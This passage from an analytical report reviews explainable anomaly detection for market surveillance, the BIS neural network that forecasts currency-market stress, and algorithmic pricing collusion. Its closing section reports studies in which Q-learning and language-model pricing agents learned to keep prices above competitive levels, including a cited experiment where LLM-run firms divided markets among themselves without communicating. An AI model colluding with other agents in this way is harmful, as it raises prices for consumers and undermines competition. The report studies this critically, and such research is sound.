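| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Speed | Use to an analyst |
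|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Correct total, but hides combinations | Depends on the comparison group | Fast for tree models, slow for most others | Suggests which inputs to check first |
| Local surrogate | Approximate | Can differ between runs | Slow | Much the same as Shapley values, but less reliable |
| Counterfactual | Exact for the change it describes | Several answers may be equally good | Slow for large models | Shows what would have prevented the alert |
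| Similar past cases | Depends on the measure of similarity | Changes as the archive grows | Fast | Supplies a precedent, with its outcome |
| Interpretable detector | Complete | Same as the detector | No extra time | High, if the inputs mean something to the analyst |

LIME usually fits a weighted sum to its altered copies of a case. A weighted sum has no term for combinations of inputs, so it would hide the pairing of large orders with heavy cancelling, just as Shapley values do. The result also depends on how different the copies are. If they barely differ from the account, the score hardly changes and there is little to fit. If they differ a lot, the weights partly describe accounts that trade in other ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that methods based on altered copies are less stable than methods based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds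 to tiny changes in each input.

Counterfactuals explain the running example better. With ordinary order sizes, the account would have scored 0.50, and with an ordinary cancellation rate, 0.45. From both results, an analyst can see that the combination was responsible, and anyone can check them by rerunning the detector. With many inputs, though, finding the smallest change that would alter the result takes a long search. One of the 20 finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) called this "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A regulator should also be careful about showing counterfactuals to the trader, who could use them to stay just below the threshold.

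The software might explain an alert by showing the three most similar accounts in the regulator's archive and what investigators concluded about each. An isolation forest can measure similarity by how often two accounts end up in the same small group. Investigators are used to reasoning from precedent, and the old files contain evidence and innocent explanations that no attribution could supply. But confirmed cases are scarce. Most of the similar accounts will be ones that nobody investigated or that an analyst cleared in a hurry, so old mistakes may spread to new cases.

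#### Detectors that need no separate explanation

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) presents a detector called WAND that produces its explanation as it calculates the score. WAND combines each record's inputs into a single number using random weights, then measures how far that number lies from the median across all records. It repeats this with many sets of weights, and the sets that make a record look extreme serve as the explanation for its score.

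In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 accounts, orders and trades usually rise and fall together. The typical distance from the median is 10 for orders and 10 for trades, but only 4 for orders minus trades. One account has 20 more orders than the median (two typical distances) and 10 fewer trades (one typical distance). Neither is unusual alone, but orders minus trades is 30 above its median, or 7.5 typical distances. WAND treats anything up to about 3.7 as normal in a sample of this size, so it would flag the account and report "many orders for so few trades". This explanation is clearer than dividing the anomaly score between orders and trades.

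In Diop's tests on 47 public datasets, WAND detected anomalies about as accurately as 16 established methods. Its explanations were more accurate than those of SHAP and LIME, which reran the detector hundreds to thousands of times for each record. However, a set of weights on 50 inputs would be much harder to read than a set on two.

Another approach is to choose inputs that explain themselves. Porcelli (2025), in *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection*, did this for TIPS, which settles instant payments between European banks. The detector follows four things, second by second:

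- how long TIPS takes to check a payment and pass it on;
- how long the receiving bank takes to reply;
- how long TIPS then takes to settle the payment;
- how many payments it settles.

If only the reply time is abnormal, a simple rule places the fault outside TIPS. On August 11, 2023, a network provider had problems for about 15 minutes. Reply times rose from under a second to more than ten seconds, and the number of settled payments fell by 79%, while the two internal times stayed normal. Specialists later confirmed that the fault was outside TIPS, as the rule had indicated.

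One real incident is a weak test, and the rules don't cover a fault that slows both sides, but operators could act on the result immediately. Porcelli considers SHAP and LIME impractical in real time when there are many inputs. A market regulator could apply the idea by replacing raw message counts with inputs such as "share of the best bid that this account cancelled within a second".

### Three detectors and their results

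Three recent studies each offer a detector with an explanation attached. All of them report encouraging results that look weaker on closer inspection.

#### Bank transactions

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026) pairs an isolation forest of 100 trees with SHAP to help banks' internal auditors. The data are 10,000 synthetic transactions with four inputs: the amount, the hour, the number of transactions from the account within 24 hours, and whether the location was unusual. Lodhi made 500 of the transactions anomalous by giving them extreme values.

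The forest had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88, compared with 0.85 and 0.82 for an autoencoder. The forest's figures were the same without SHAP, because SHAP runs after the forest has produced its results.

An isolation forest is good at finding extreme values, but real fraudsters try to avoid them. The anomalies were also unrealistically common, at 5% of transactions. If one transaction in 1,000 were fraudulent and the forest made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall to 16%.

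Lodhi set the forest to flag 5% of transactions. If it raised 500 alerts and there were 500 anomalies, precision and recall would have to be equal, but the reported values differ. Lodhi may have calculated them on only part of the data, though he doesn't say so.

The amount ranked first by Shapley value, and the number of transactions ranked second. This ranking partly reflects how Lodhi created the anomalies, so it is weak evidence of which features distinguish real fraud.

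#### AIMM-X

*AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) calculates its score by adding up six factors, so each factor's contribution is known without using Shapley values. The factors include unusual returns, unusual volatility and spikes in public attention on sites such as Reddit. The system flagged 233 "suspicious windows" in daily data for 24 US shares and funds in 2024. The prices were real, but Neela simulated the attention data.

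On average, unusual returns contributed 126,970 points to a window's score, while the other five factors together contributed about 13. The 15 highest-ranked windows all started on January 10, two days after the data began.

This cluster is far more likely to come from a fault in the calculation than from the inflation figures and Federal Reserve comments that Neela connects it with. The system compares each day's return with the previous 20 days, measured in standard deviations, and squares the result. On January 10 it had almost no earlier returns to compare with, so the standard deviation was close to zero and an ordinary price move produced a very large result. Meta's window from January 10 to 12 scored 7.2 million, while its other 11 windows averaged about 16.

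Neela acknowledges that the short history inflated early scores and says the ranking excludes values above 20 standard deviations. But three days at 20 standard deviations would add only 1,200 points, so the exclusion can't have worked.

The explanation was perfectly faithful to the score, but the score was useless for ranking. A faithful explanation shows an analyst what the detector did, not whether it made sense. Still, outsiders could use the published breakdown to find the fault with a little arithmetic, which would have been much harder with a neural network. Neela has not yet tested the system on known cases of manipulation.

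#### Four networks for four kinds of trouble

In *Explainable Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection in Financial Networks via Adaptive Expert Routing*, Li and Fan (2025) wanted a detector that could distinguish between kinds of market stress. They point out that a regulator may need to respond differently to a shortage of buyers and sellers than to a sudden price shock.

The system divides 29 inputs among four neural networks, called experts. One specialises in price shocks, one in liquidity (how easily people can trade), one in trouble that spreads between companies, and one in reversing trends. Each expert reconstructs its own inputs, and large errors count as anomalies. Another network, the router, sets how much weight each expert gets for each share, and these weights serve as the explanation. An index then combines the scores of all the shares into one measure of market pressure.

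Li and Fan trained the system on 100 US shares from 2017 to 2021, used 2022 to set its alert levels, and tested it on 2023 and 2024. It detected all six stress events they had chosen, with an average of 3.7 days' warning, while the best of ten other methods detected four.

A "detection" was easy to achieve, though, because the index only had to exceed its 85th percentile on at least one day in a seven-day window. An index that did so at random on 15% of days would register a detection in 68% of windows. It would detect about four of the six events, as many as the best rivals, and all six about one time in ten. These odds would differ for a real index, which tends to stay high or low for several days. Li and Fan do not report how often their index raised an alert when nothing happened.

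The events also overlap. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. Regulators closed Signature Bank on Sunday, March 12, but Li and Fan date that event to March 13. The index first crossed its threshold on March 10, too late to warn of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. By Li and Fan's dates and definition, that crossing would still count as three days' warning of Signature Bank's.

The weights distinguished a banking crisis from a market-wide one. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the weight on the price-shock expert rose by 88% for bank shares and 2% for others. In August 2024, when investors rushed to unwind trades funded with borrowed yen, it rose by 31% for bank shares and 39% for others. However, the average anomaly scores of the two groups were enough to make the same distinction.

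Learned weights like these, also used in the BIS model that forecasts market stress, show which part of a model had the most influence, not what caused the stress. They also reflect training choices. For example, Li and Fan favoured the liquidity and contagion experts at the start of training and penalised the model if any expert's average weight fell outside a set range.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

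Lodhi asked five audit and compliance professionals to rate the explanations for 20 alerts, and the average rating was 4.3 out of 5. This shows that the participants liked the explanations, but it doesn't support Lodhi's conclusion that the explanations improved the quality of decisions, because the participants didn't make any decisions that Lodhi could check. They said the attributions gave them the language they needed to draft audit findings, which could save time but could also make a false alert sound convincing.

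Other professionals are less enthusiastic. Several interviewed by Evite and colleagues found that SHAP was not intuitive enough for ordinary users. One had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business team, who were used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models and couldn't follow the plots, so the interviewee translated them by hand into descriptions of how each input affected the result. Another used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words. A person still has to check this second explanation, because it can read well without matching what the detector did.

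One interviewee reported that financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case. With that deadline, an analyst can spend a few minutes on an explanation but would not rerun it with several comparison groups.

Evite and colleagues distinguish tests of whether an explanation matches the model from tests of whether people can do their jobs better with it. For market surveillance, a test of the second kind could work as follows:

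1. Collect old alerts whose outcomes investigators have established, including plenty of false ones.
2. Randomly give analysts the trading data alone, the data with the score, or the data with the score and an explanation.
3. Record whether they escalate or close each case, and how long they take.
4. Count correct decisions separately for real and false alerts.

The group with only the data is important because a bare score might distract people from the evidence, and explanations could then improve on the score without improving on the data alone. The false alerts matter because an explanation that helps analysts catch more manipulators might also persuade them to pursue more honest traders, which an average over all alerts could hide.

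### Interpretable models or opaque ones with safeguards

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its reader can't tell which. Rudin also disputes that accurate models usually have to be opaque, at least when the data has meaningful inputs. WAND's results support this, as does research cited by Evite and colleagues, in which some interpretable financial models performed almost as well as opaque ones.

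Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that interpretable models are preferable in principle for critical activities. But they think a ban on opaque models would stop banks and insurers from using better tools to manage risk. They would allow a model that falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explanation if it is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Firms would have to justify the extra complexity by comparing it with simpler models in a range of scenarios. They would also need safeguards:

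- frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, some of them by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring of its output, with better control of its data and more human oversight;
- an automatic mechanism that halts the model in extreme conditions, and readiness to stop using it quickly if it proves faulty.

They also recommend using several explanation methods together, because one may not be informative enough for a complex model. This would help with honest mistakes, such as a badly chosen comparison group. It would be less reassuring when a firm has something to hide, because people can make post hoc explanations misleading.

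Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their proposal for models that firms use, and it fits a regulator's own detector less well. A lender can eventually compare its forecasts with the loans that went bad, but a regulator rarely learns about the manipulation it missed, so it can hardly show that an opaque detector is unambiguously better. In the Indian options data from 2024, the autoencoder caught only two more known days of manipulation than the isolation forest, a difference that could easily be luck.

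A regulator that switches off a faulty detector leaves the market unwatched if it has no other, whereas a bank that stops using a faulty lending model can go back to having staff assess loans. The regulator therefore needs a simpler detector running alongside the main one.

However, a regulator's detector only selects which cases to examine. A false alert takes up an analyst's time, and the analyst can reconstruct what happened from the order records without relying on the score. Opacity is therefore more tolerable here than in a model that makes decisions by itself. Rudin's argument applies fully if a regulator wants to use the score or its explanation as evidence against a trader.

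It would make sense for a regulator to run an interpretable detector and an opaque one on the same orders. Analysts could then investigate a random sample of the accounts that only one detector flagged, without knowing which detector had flagged each account. After a few months, the regulator would know whether the opaque detector was finding real cases that the interpretable one missed, and how many hours analysts had spent on false alerts for each of those cases.

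## The BIS model that forecasts market stress

The detectors described so far score trading that has already happened. Central banks also want months of warning that a market may stop working properly, so that they have time to find out why. In September 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which does research for central banks, published *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a neural network trained to forecast strain in the currency market about three months ahead. The network also shows how much weight it gives each input every day. The researchers passed the names of heavily weighted inputs to a language model, which searched the news for possible causes.

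### Euros, dollars and yen

Suppose one euro buys $1.10 and one dollar buys ¥150. Changing euros into dollars and then into yen gives ¥165 per euro. If the direct rate is ¥165.20, there is a gap of ¥0.20:

gap = yen per euro − (dollars per euro × yen per dollar)

A trader with €1 million can sell it for ¥165.2 million, use the yen to buy $1,101,333, and use the dollars to buy €1,001,212. The profit is €1,212 before costs. This triangular arbitrage closes the gap because selling euros for yen lowers the direct rate, while the other two trades raise the indirect one.

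In currencies this heavily traded, gaps should vanish within seconds. If they persist, the banks and trading firms that normally close them may be short of funding or unwilling to take risks. The same kinds of firms keep other markets working, so the gaps can be a sign of wider trouble. Aquilina and colleagues cite research that found more such price gaps around the Asian crisis of 1997, the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the global financial crisis of 2008.

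The researchers measured the gap every minute, using prices halfway between the bid and the ask, and calculated its standard deviation for each day. They didn't use a simple average because a gap of +¥0.02 in the morning and −¥0.02 in the afternoon would cancel out. They then smoothed the daily values with a 20-day average.

The daily figure averaged ¥0.013, or roughly 0.01% of the exchange rate. In the same data, the euro-dollar bid-ask spread alone averaged 0.0225%, so on a normal day nobody could have made money from these gaps. The measure mostly shows how loosely the three prices follow each other. It is still useful because prices can drift further apart when spreads widen, and wide spreads are themselves a sign of market stress.

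### How the network makes a forecast

Each day, the network forecasts the average of this measure over a 20-day window that starts 60 business days later. It has 125 daily inputs, including gaps in other currency triangles, bid-ask spreads, share indexes, bond yields and several measures of expected volatility. Some are "risk reversals", which compare the prices of options that pay off if a currency rises with those of options that pay off if it falls. The calculation has four steps:

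1. Put every input on the same scale, as a number of standard deviations from its average in the training years.
2. Give each input a score, based on current and past data and the time of year. A separate part of the network does this.
3. Convert the scores into weights that add up to one, and multiply each input by its weight divided by the largest weight. The top input passes through at full strength and the others shrink.
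4. Calculate the forecast from the shrunken inputs and the network's memory of earlier days.

If *o*ⱼ is the score of input *j*, its weight is

*w*ⱼ = e^(*o*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(*o*ₖ/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the formula favours the highest scores. The network learns it during training. With only three inputs, the weights might be:

| Input | Score | Weight if τ = 1 | Weight if τ = 0.5 |
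|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reversal | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Bond yield | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Share index | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The memory makes the network "recurrent". It reads the data one day at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each day to the next. For each number in the memory,

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new information

where *f* and *i* are between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them every day. On a quiet day, *f* might be 0.9 and *i* 0.2, so a memory of 0.8 and new information of −0.5 give 0.62. On a turbulent day, *f* might be 0.1 and *i* 1, which gives −0.42. The network can therefore switch quickly from treating the market as calm to treating it as stressed, and the same inputs will then produce a different forecast.

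### What the tests found

Aquilina and colleagues trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2024. Because the 20-day averages for neighbouring days mostly overlap, they used only every twentieth day, which left 43 observations. They compared the network with an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values and, at this horizon, more or less repeats today's value.

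| Test | Result (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Network's error minus the autoregressive model's, 43 observations | 0.0007 (0.0002) |
| The same on ten dates of market stress | 0.0007 (0.0003) |
| Coefficient on the network's forecast when used to predict the true value | 0.469 (0.069), R-squared 53.2% |
| The same with the autoregressive forecast added | 0.418 (0.082), R-squared 54.6% |

The network's error was higher than the simple model's by a statistically significant margin, both overall and on the stress dates. The difference equals 39% of the standard deviation of the quantity being forecast, though Aquilina and colleagues call it small.

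They still consider the network useful because its forecasts moved with the true value. A model that repeats today's value can only show stress once it has started. Suppose the measure is 0.008 today and will be 0.012 in three months. The simple model predicts 0.008 and misses by 0.004. A network that predicts 0.016 misses by just as much, but it correctly predicts a rise. Two rows of the table support this argument. The third shows that the network's forecasts explained just over half of the variation in the true value. The fourth shows that when the network's forecast and the autoregressive one were tested together, only the network's remained significant.

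This defence would be more convincing if the network had done better on the stress dates, when a warning matters most. The ten dates are a rough test, though. The researchers chose them from the news, and the currency gaps may not have widened on all of them. Several, such as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 and the takeover of Credit Suisse two weeks later, are so close together that their 20-day averages overlap, so the ten dates amount to about six separate episodes.

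#### Whether the forecasts are steady

Aquilina and colleagues also argue that the network's forecasts are less noisy than both the true values and the simple model's forecasts, so a forecast of trouble is "very likely to materialise". Gelos (2025), a co-author, repeats the argument in the speech *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets* and stresses that supervisors need to avoid false alarms.

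The test results cast doubt on this. In a regression with one input, the coefficient equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the output's standard deviation to the input's. Here the correlation is √0.532, or 0.73, so the forecasts' standard deviation was 0.73 / 0.469 = 1.56 times that of the true values. The forecasts probably looked smooth from day to day but swung too widely over several months. When the forecast rose by 0.002, the true value rose by only about 0.0009 on average. Predicting the test period's average every day would have produced a lower mean squared error than the network did, though nobody could have known that average beforehand.

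A supervisor could correct for the exaggeration by shrinking the forecasts, but would need new data to check that the correction held. The researchers do not report how often the network raises false alarms. To measure this separately, they would have to choose a threshold and count how often the forecast crossed it without trouble following.

There is also some doubt about how far ahead the network can forecast. In the test years, its forecast for a given day had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true value on that day, and an equally high correlation with the value 70 days earlier, soon after the network had made the forecast. A model that slowly followed current conditions would show much the same pattern.

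### March 2023 and the start of Covid-19

The network's best result came before the banking turmoil of March 2023. Its forecasts for that month, made in late 2022, pointed to rising strain, although its training data ended two years earlier and none of its inputs directly concerned banks. It also gave some warning before September 2022, when British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them quickly.

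This is encouraging, but two or three episodes are weak evidence. The forecast was fairly stable until mid-2022. It may then have reflected a general worsening of market conditions as interest rates rose, in which case it would have seemed to predict any problem that followed.

The network missed the market stress at the onset of Covid-19, even though those months were in its training data. Gelos attributes this to a lack of signals in markets beforehand. A network with more parameters than data points could have memorised the episode, so the failure is mildly reassuring that its other results don't come from memorisation. But it also means that a calm forecast gives no assurance against shocks that start outside the financial system.

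### Whether a weight is an explanation

In an October 2025 policy brief, Aquilina and colleagues wrote that the weights "make the model's reasoning explicit". They suggested that a sudden change in a weight could itself be an early warning, and that supervisors could use the inputs with the largest weights to decide where to look when the forecast rises.

The paper's results count against the first use. The weights on many inputs changed a good deal before mid-2022 while the forecast barely moved, and some changes did not coincide with any known stress. On nine of the ten stress dates, at least one of the selected weights changed considerably, but it was not always the same one (the exception was the downgrade of the Chinese property developer Evergrande in June 2021). The weight on euro liquidity, for example, moved around the events of 2022 and March 2023, but not around those of 2021.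 The researchers did not report how often at least one weight changes this much on an ordinary day, so it is hard to tell how much the nine matches mean.

The second use is more promising, but a weight is a poor guide to what produced a forecast. It shows how much of an input passes to the later layers, which can then amplify or discard it. Suppose input A passes at full strength and input B at 40%, and the later layers multiply A by 0.1 and B by 2. If both inputs are one standard deviation above average, A adds 0.1 to the forecast and B adds 0.8. A supervisor who relied on the weights would investigate A, even though B contributed more to the forecast.

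The weights have other gaps:

- They are never negative, so they do not show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.
- They add up to one, so an input can lose weight just because another gained some.
- Today's weights leave out the memory, which may hold the data that mattered most.

A heavy weight therefore suggests which input to examine, but a supervisor still has to check whether that input produced the warning. A simple test is to set the input to its average over the past few months, rerun the network and see whether the warning disappears. If the forecast hardly changes, the input was not the reason for it.

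### Finding a story in the news

Aquilina and colleagues demonstrated the news search on the "Treasury tantrum" of autumn 2023, when yields on US government bonds rose to a peak on October 19. In July, the network had forecast wider gaps for October. The researchers gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news articles from the first half of July and told it which four inputs the network had flagged: a dollar-franc risk reversal, a forward rate between the Australian and US dollars, and the gaps in two currency triangles. They asked it for the three developments that a supervisor should monitor.

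An article co-written by Gelos for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) lists the answers: disagreement about the Federal Reserve's policy, the dollar's fall to a 15-month low, and sharp rises in currencies such as the Mexican peso, which suggested that too many investors had made the same trade. The researchers count the first answer as a success because it relates to the later rise in yields.

It is weak evidence, because people disagree about the Federal Reserve's policy in most months. The prompt also required exactly three developments, so "nothing stood out" was not an allowed answer. With 1,000 articles to choose from, the language model could have found something plausible for almost any alarm and almost any four inputs. The researchers did not repeat the test on the same articles with four randomly chosen inputs, so they could not show whether the weights made any difference.

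The researchers did try a search without the network's weights, on the rush to unwind yen-funded trades on August 5, 2024. They gave a language model 200 to 300 articles from each of the two previous business days. Its output for the August 1 articles included a warning that a stronger yen could set off this kind of rush. Its three warnings for August 2, the last business day before the turmoil, were about US bond yields, Asian share prices and hedge funds' bearish bets, and none was about the yen.

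Another problem with the 2023 test is that Gemini 2.5 Pro may already have been trained on accounts of the Treasury tantrum when it identified disagreement over the Federal Reserve. Aquilina and colleagues chose the model because they believed its training data ended in early 2023, before the tantrum, but Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. They ruled out other language models because of the same risk.

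A fair test would use news from after the language model's training cutoff and include dates when the network forecast calm. For each date, the language model would receive either the inputs the network weighted most heavily or random ones, and it could answer that it had found nothing. Supervisors would judge the answers without knowing which inputs had produced them. If they could not tell the two sets of answers apart, the weights would be adding nothing to the search.

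Gelos's speech was more modest than the policy brief. "We do not claim that we built the ultimate stress forecasting model," he said, adding that staff still entered the inputs into the language model by hand.

### A forest and a newspaper index

Two other central-bank projects explain their results differently. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, 2025), another BIS paper, uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and explains its forecasts with Shapley values. *A SPOT in the dark* (Kellner, Lang and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), uses a language model to rate newspaper articles for signs of coming trouble.

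| | Aquilina and colleagues | Aldasoro and colleagues | Kellner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main data** | 125 daily market series | 44 monthly predictors, plus market-stress indexes | About 1.07 million *Financial Times* articles |
| **What it measures** | Euro-yen gaps three months ahead | Severe stress in three US markets, 1–12 months ahead | Probability and severity of events that could trigger a crisis |
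| **Explanation** | Weights on the inputs, then a news search | Shapley values | Breakdown by type of event |
| **Compared with simpler measures** | Larger errors | Smaller errors in two markets of three | Better fit to past downturns |

All three rely on market prices, published totals or news. They could not have shown which funds held the same shares in August 2007, or which would have to sell next. But a warning three months ahead would give a supervisor time to ask firms for that information, whereas a measure like VPIN was meant to warn of trouble within hours.

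#### The tree-based model

Aldasoro and colleagues built stress indexes for US government bonds, short-term lending between financial firms (the money market) and currencies. They wanted to forecast how bad conditions could plausibly get, so they estimated high percentiles of each index. For the 90th percentile, the true value should exceed the forecast only one time in ten. The penalty for a forecast is therefore 0.9 if the true value is one point above it and 0.1 if the true value is one point below. This suits a supervisor who would rather have a false alarm than miss real stress.

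For currency forecasts three months ahead, the forest's penalty at the 90th percentile was 27% lower than an autoregressive model's. It also did better for the money market at horizons of two months or more. It brought no significant improvement for government bonds, so it would be a poor tool for anticipating stress in the Treasury market. A conventional regression with all 44 predictors fitted past data better than the autoregressive model but forecast new data worse, which suggests that having many predictors helps only if the method can ignore the useless ones.

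These results make a stronger case for machine learning than the recurrent network's results do, because the forest beat its benchmark on data it had not been trained on. The explanation is also better, because Shapley values show which predictors raised the forecast, which lowered it and by how much, whereas the network's weights do not. For currencies, the most important predictor was the volatility that options traders expected in the euro-dollar exchange rate over the next three months. Recent stress in the currency and government bond markets also ranked near the top.

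But supervisors mostly learn from this that stress tends to follow earlier stress and nervousness. Options traders may be worried about the same thing that later causes the trouble, and the Shapley value doesn't identify it. Published totals such as the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, which mattered in the money market, give supervisors more to investigate.

#### SPOT

Kellner and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities, such as heavy borrowing, from triggers, such as a bank failure or a war. Their index, SPOT, stands for the severity and probability of triggers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to process articles from January 2005 to May 2026 in three stages:

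1. Discard articles that are not mainly about the economy or finance. This left about 654,000.
2. Keep those that describe something that could severely harm the euro area's economy or financial system within a year. This left about 146,000.
3. Rate the probability and the severity of the harm from 0 to 3, and record the expected timing and the type of event.

The index is the average of probability times severity over all economic articles, where an article without a trigger counts as zero. If 80 out of 100 articles have no trigger, 15 score 2 for both probability and severity, and five score 3 for both, the index is (15 × 4 + 5 × 9) / 100 = 1.05, close to its long-run average.

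If the index rises, a supervisor can break it down exactly to see how much of the increase came from, say, geopolitical events, and can read the articles responsible. The language model's reason for giving a particular article a 3 is still unclear, but a person can read the article and disagree. SPOT also avoids the main weakness of the BIS news search, because it rates articles from calm periods in the same way and most of them score zero. A supervisor could use such ratings to check whether disagreement over the Federal Reserve was unusual in July 2023.

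Kellner and colleagues report that the index rises ahead of major crises. In their quarterly comparison, however, it moved at the same time as an established index of financial stress, with a correlation of 0.75. This suggests that newspapers describe much of the trouble as it happens.

They also added SPOT to models of how badly the economy might do in the worst 10% of cases. This improved the fit by more than 6% one quarter ahead and more than 10% one year ahead. The improvement was about two percentage points larger when they allowed triggers to do greater harm in a vulnerable economy. These gains measure fit to past data, which is easier to achieve than accurate forecasting. The sample also contains only a few crises, and two of them started in financial markets. SPOT's geopolitical component was among the least helpful in these models, which is a reason for caution about the index's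 jump in 2026, when war in the Middle East caused a surge in geopolitical articles.

The level of the index depends heavily on the language model. On the same sample of articles, GPT-4o-mini found triggers in 24.2%, GPT-5-mini in 10.8% and GPT-4o in 7.8%. The indexes still rose and fell together, and GPT-4o-mini's had correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 with the other two. A central bank could therefore act on a sharp rise but not on a fixed threshold, and it would have to recalculate the index's whole history whenever it changed models.

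Hindsight is a concern here too, because GPT-4o-mini's training data ran to October 2023 and may have covered how most of the crises turned out. Kellner and colleagues instructed the model to use only the article it was given, but nobody can be sure that it did. They also compared its decisions with those of GPT-5-mini, which has a later cutoff. The decisions matched for about 83% of articles, whether the articles dated from before, between or after the two cutoffs, so hindsight does not seem to have changed many decisions about whether an article described a trigger. The jump in 2026 is better evidence that the index can respond to events as they unfold, because GPT-4o-mini's training data cannot have covered that war.

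## Detecting collusion between pricing algorithms

A model that looks for market stress reacts to unusual price movements, so it may miss collusion, which can keep prices high and nearly constant. Economists define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps sellers from undercutting each other. People usually set up such a scheme by communicating, and US courts generally look for evidence that they did. Pricing software may reach the same result without communication, even when no single seller has the market power of a pivotal power station.

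### How two algorithms can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two online shops sell the same phone charger, which costs each of them $5. Every day, each shop charges either $10 or $8.

| This shop's price | Rival's price | Chargers sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 20 | $100 |
| $8 | $10 | 40 | $120 |
| $8 | $8 | 24 | $72 |
| $10 | $8 | 4 | $20 |

A shop that cares only about today should charge $8 whatever its rival does. Both shops then make $72.

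Now suppose both follow a rule of charging $10 if their prices were the same yesterday and $8 if they were different. As long as neither cuts its price, each makes $100 a day. If one cuts to $8, it makes $120 that day. The next day both charge $8 and make $72 each, and then they go back to $10. The shop that cut its price gains $20 on the first day and loses $28 on the second. Even if it values tomorrow's money at 95% of today's, the loss is worth $26.60, so cutting doesn't pay.

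A common learning method called Q-learning can arrive at rules like this by trial and error. The software keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation (yesterday's prices) and a price it could charge today. The number estimates all present and future profit from that choice. After each day, the software updates one number:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow's situation)

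Here α is the learning rate and δ is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, 0.95 in this example. Suppose the software estimates that undercutting a rival's $10 price is worth $2,050, which is too high. It undercuts the rival and makes $120, and its highest estimate for the next day's situation is $1,972. With α at 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 2,050 + 0.15 × (120 + 0.95 × 1,972), or about $2,042. After many such trials, the estimate settles near $1,993. This is less than the $2,000 value of staying at $10, so the software keeps that price.

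### Calvano's simulations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning algorithms learn to collude. Each of two sellers had 15 possible prices and remembered only the previous period's prices, which gave it a table of 3,375 estimates. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.92. The algorithms chose at random at first and experimented less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither algorithm's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

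They measured the result as a "profit gain":

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (profit under full collusion − competitive profit)

If the two charger shops averaged $95 a day, Δ would be (95 − 72) / (100 − 72), or 82%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the simulated sellers achieved between 70% and 90%. The researchers then varied one representative case:

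| Version | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Demand that varies at random | 70–80% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Sellers that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row is important because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Two badly trained algorithms could overcharge simply because they never learned that a lower price would earn more. But punishment only deters a seller that takes future profits into account, and only a seller with a memory of past events can carry it out. The profit gain almost disappeared when the researchers made the algorithms short-sighted and was also small when they removed the algorithms' memory, which bad training alone would not explain.

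#### Whether the learning is too slow or too simple

In a typical setting, the algorithms took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first. However, training against one opponent is only partly useful against another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

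*Artificial Collusion*, by Arnoud den Boer and two co-authors, examined the same type of algorithm and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that it systematically learns to collude. Real markets are also more complicated than the simulations, in which costs never change and each seller sees its rival's last price perfectly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that a rival's price cut would be harder to interpret if it might reflect lower costs.

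Language models weaken the objection about speed because they are already trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research into whether language models collude without the long training that earlier algorithms needed. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and some kept prices above the competitive level.

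It is unclear how well this would carry over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical sellers, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and information.

### Fuel stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market concerns German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

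Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software in response to changes in its local market. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

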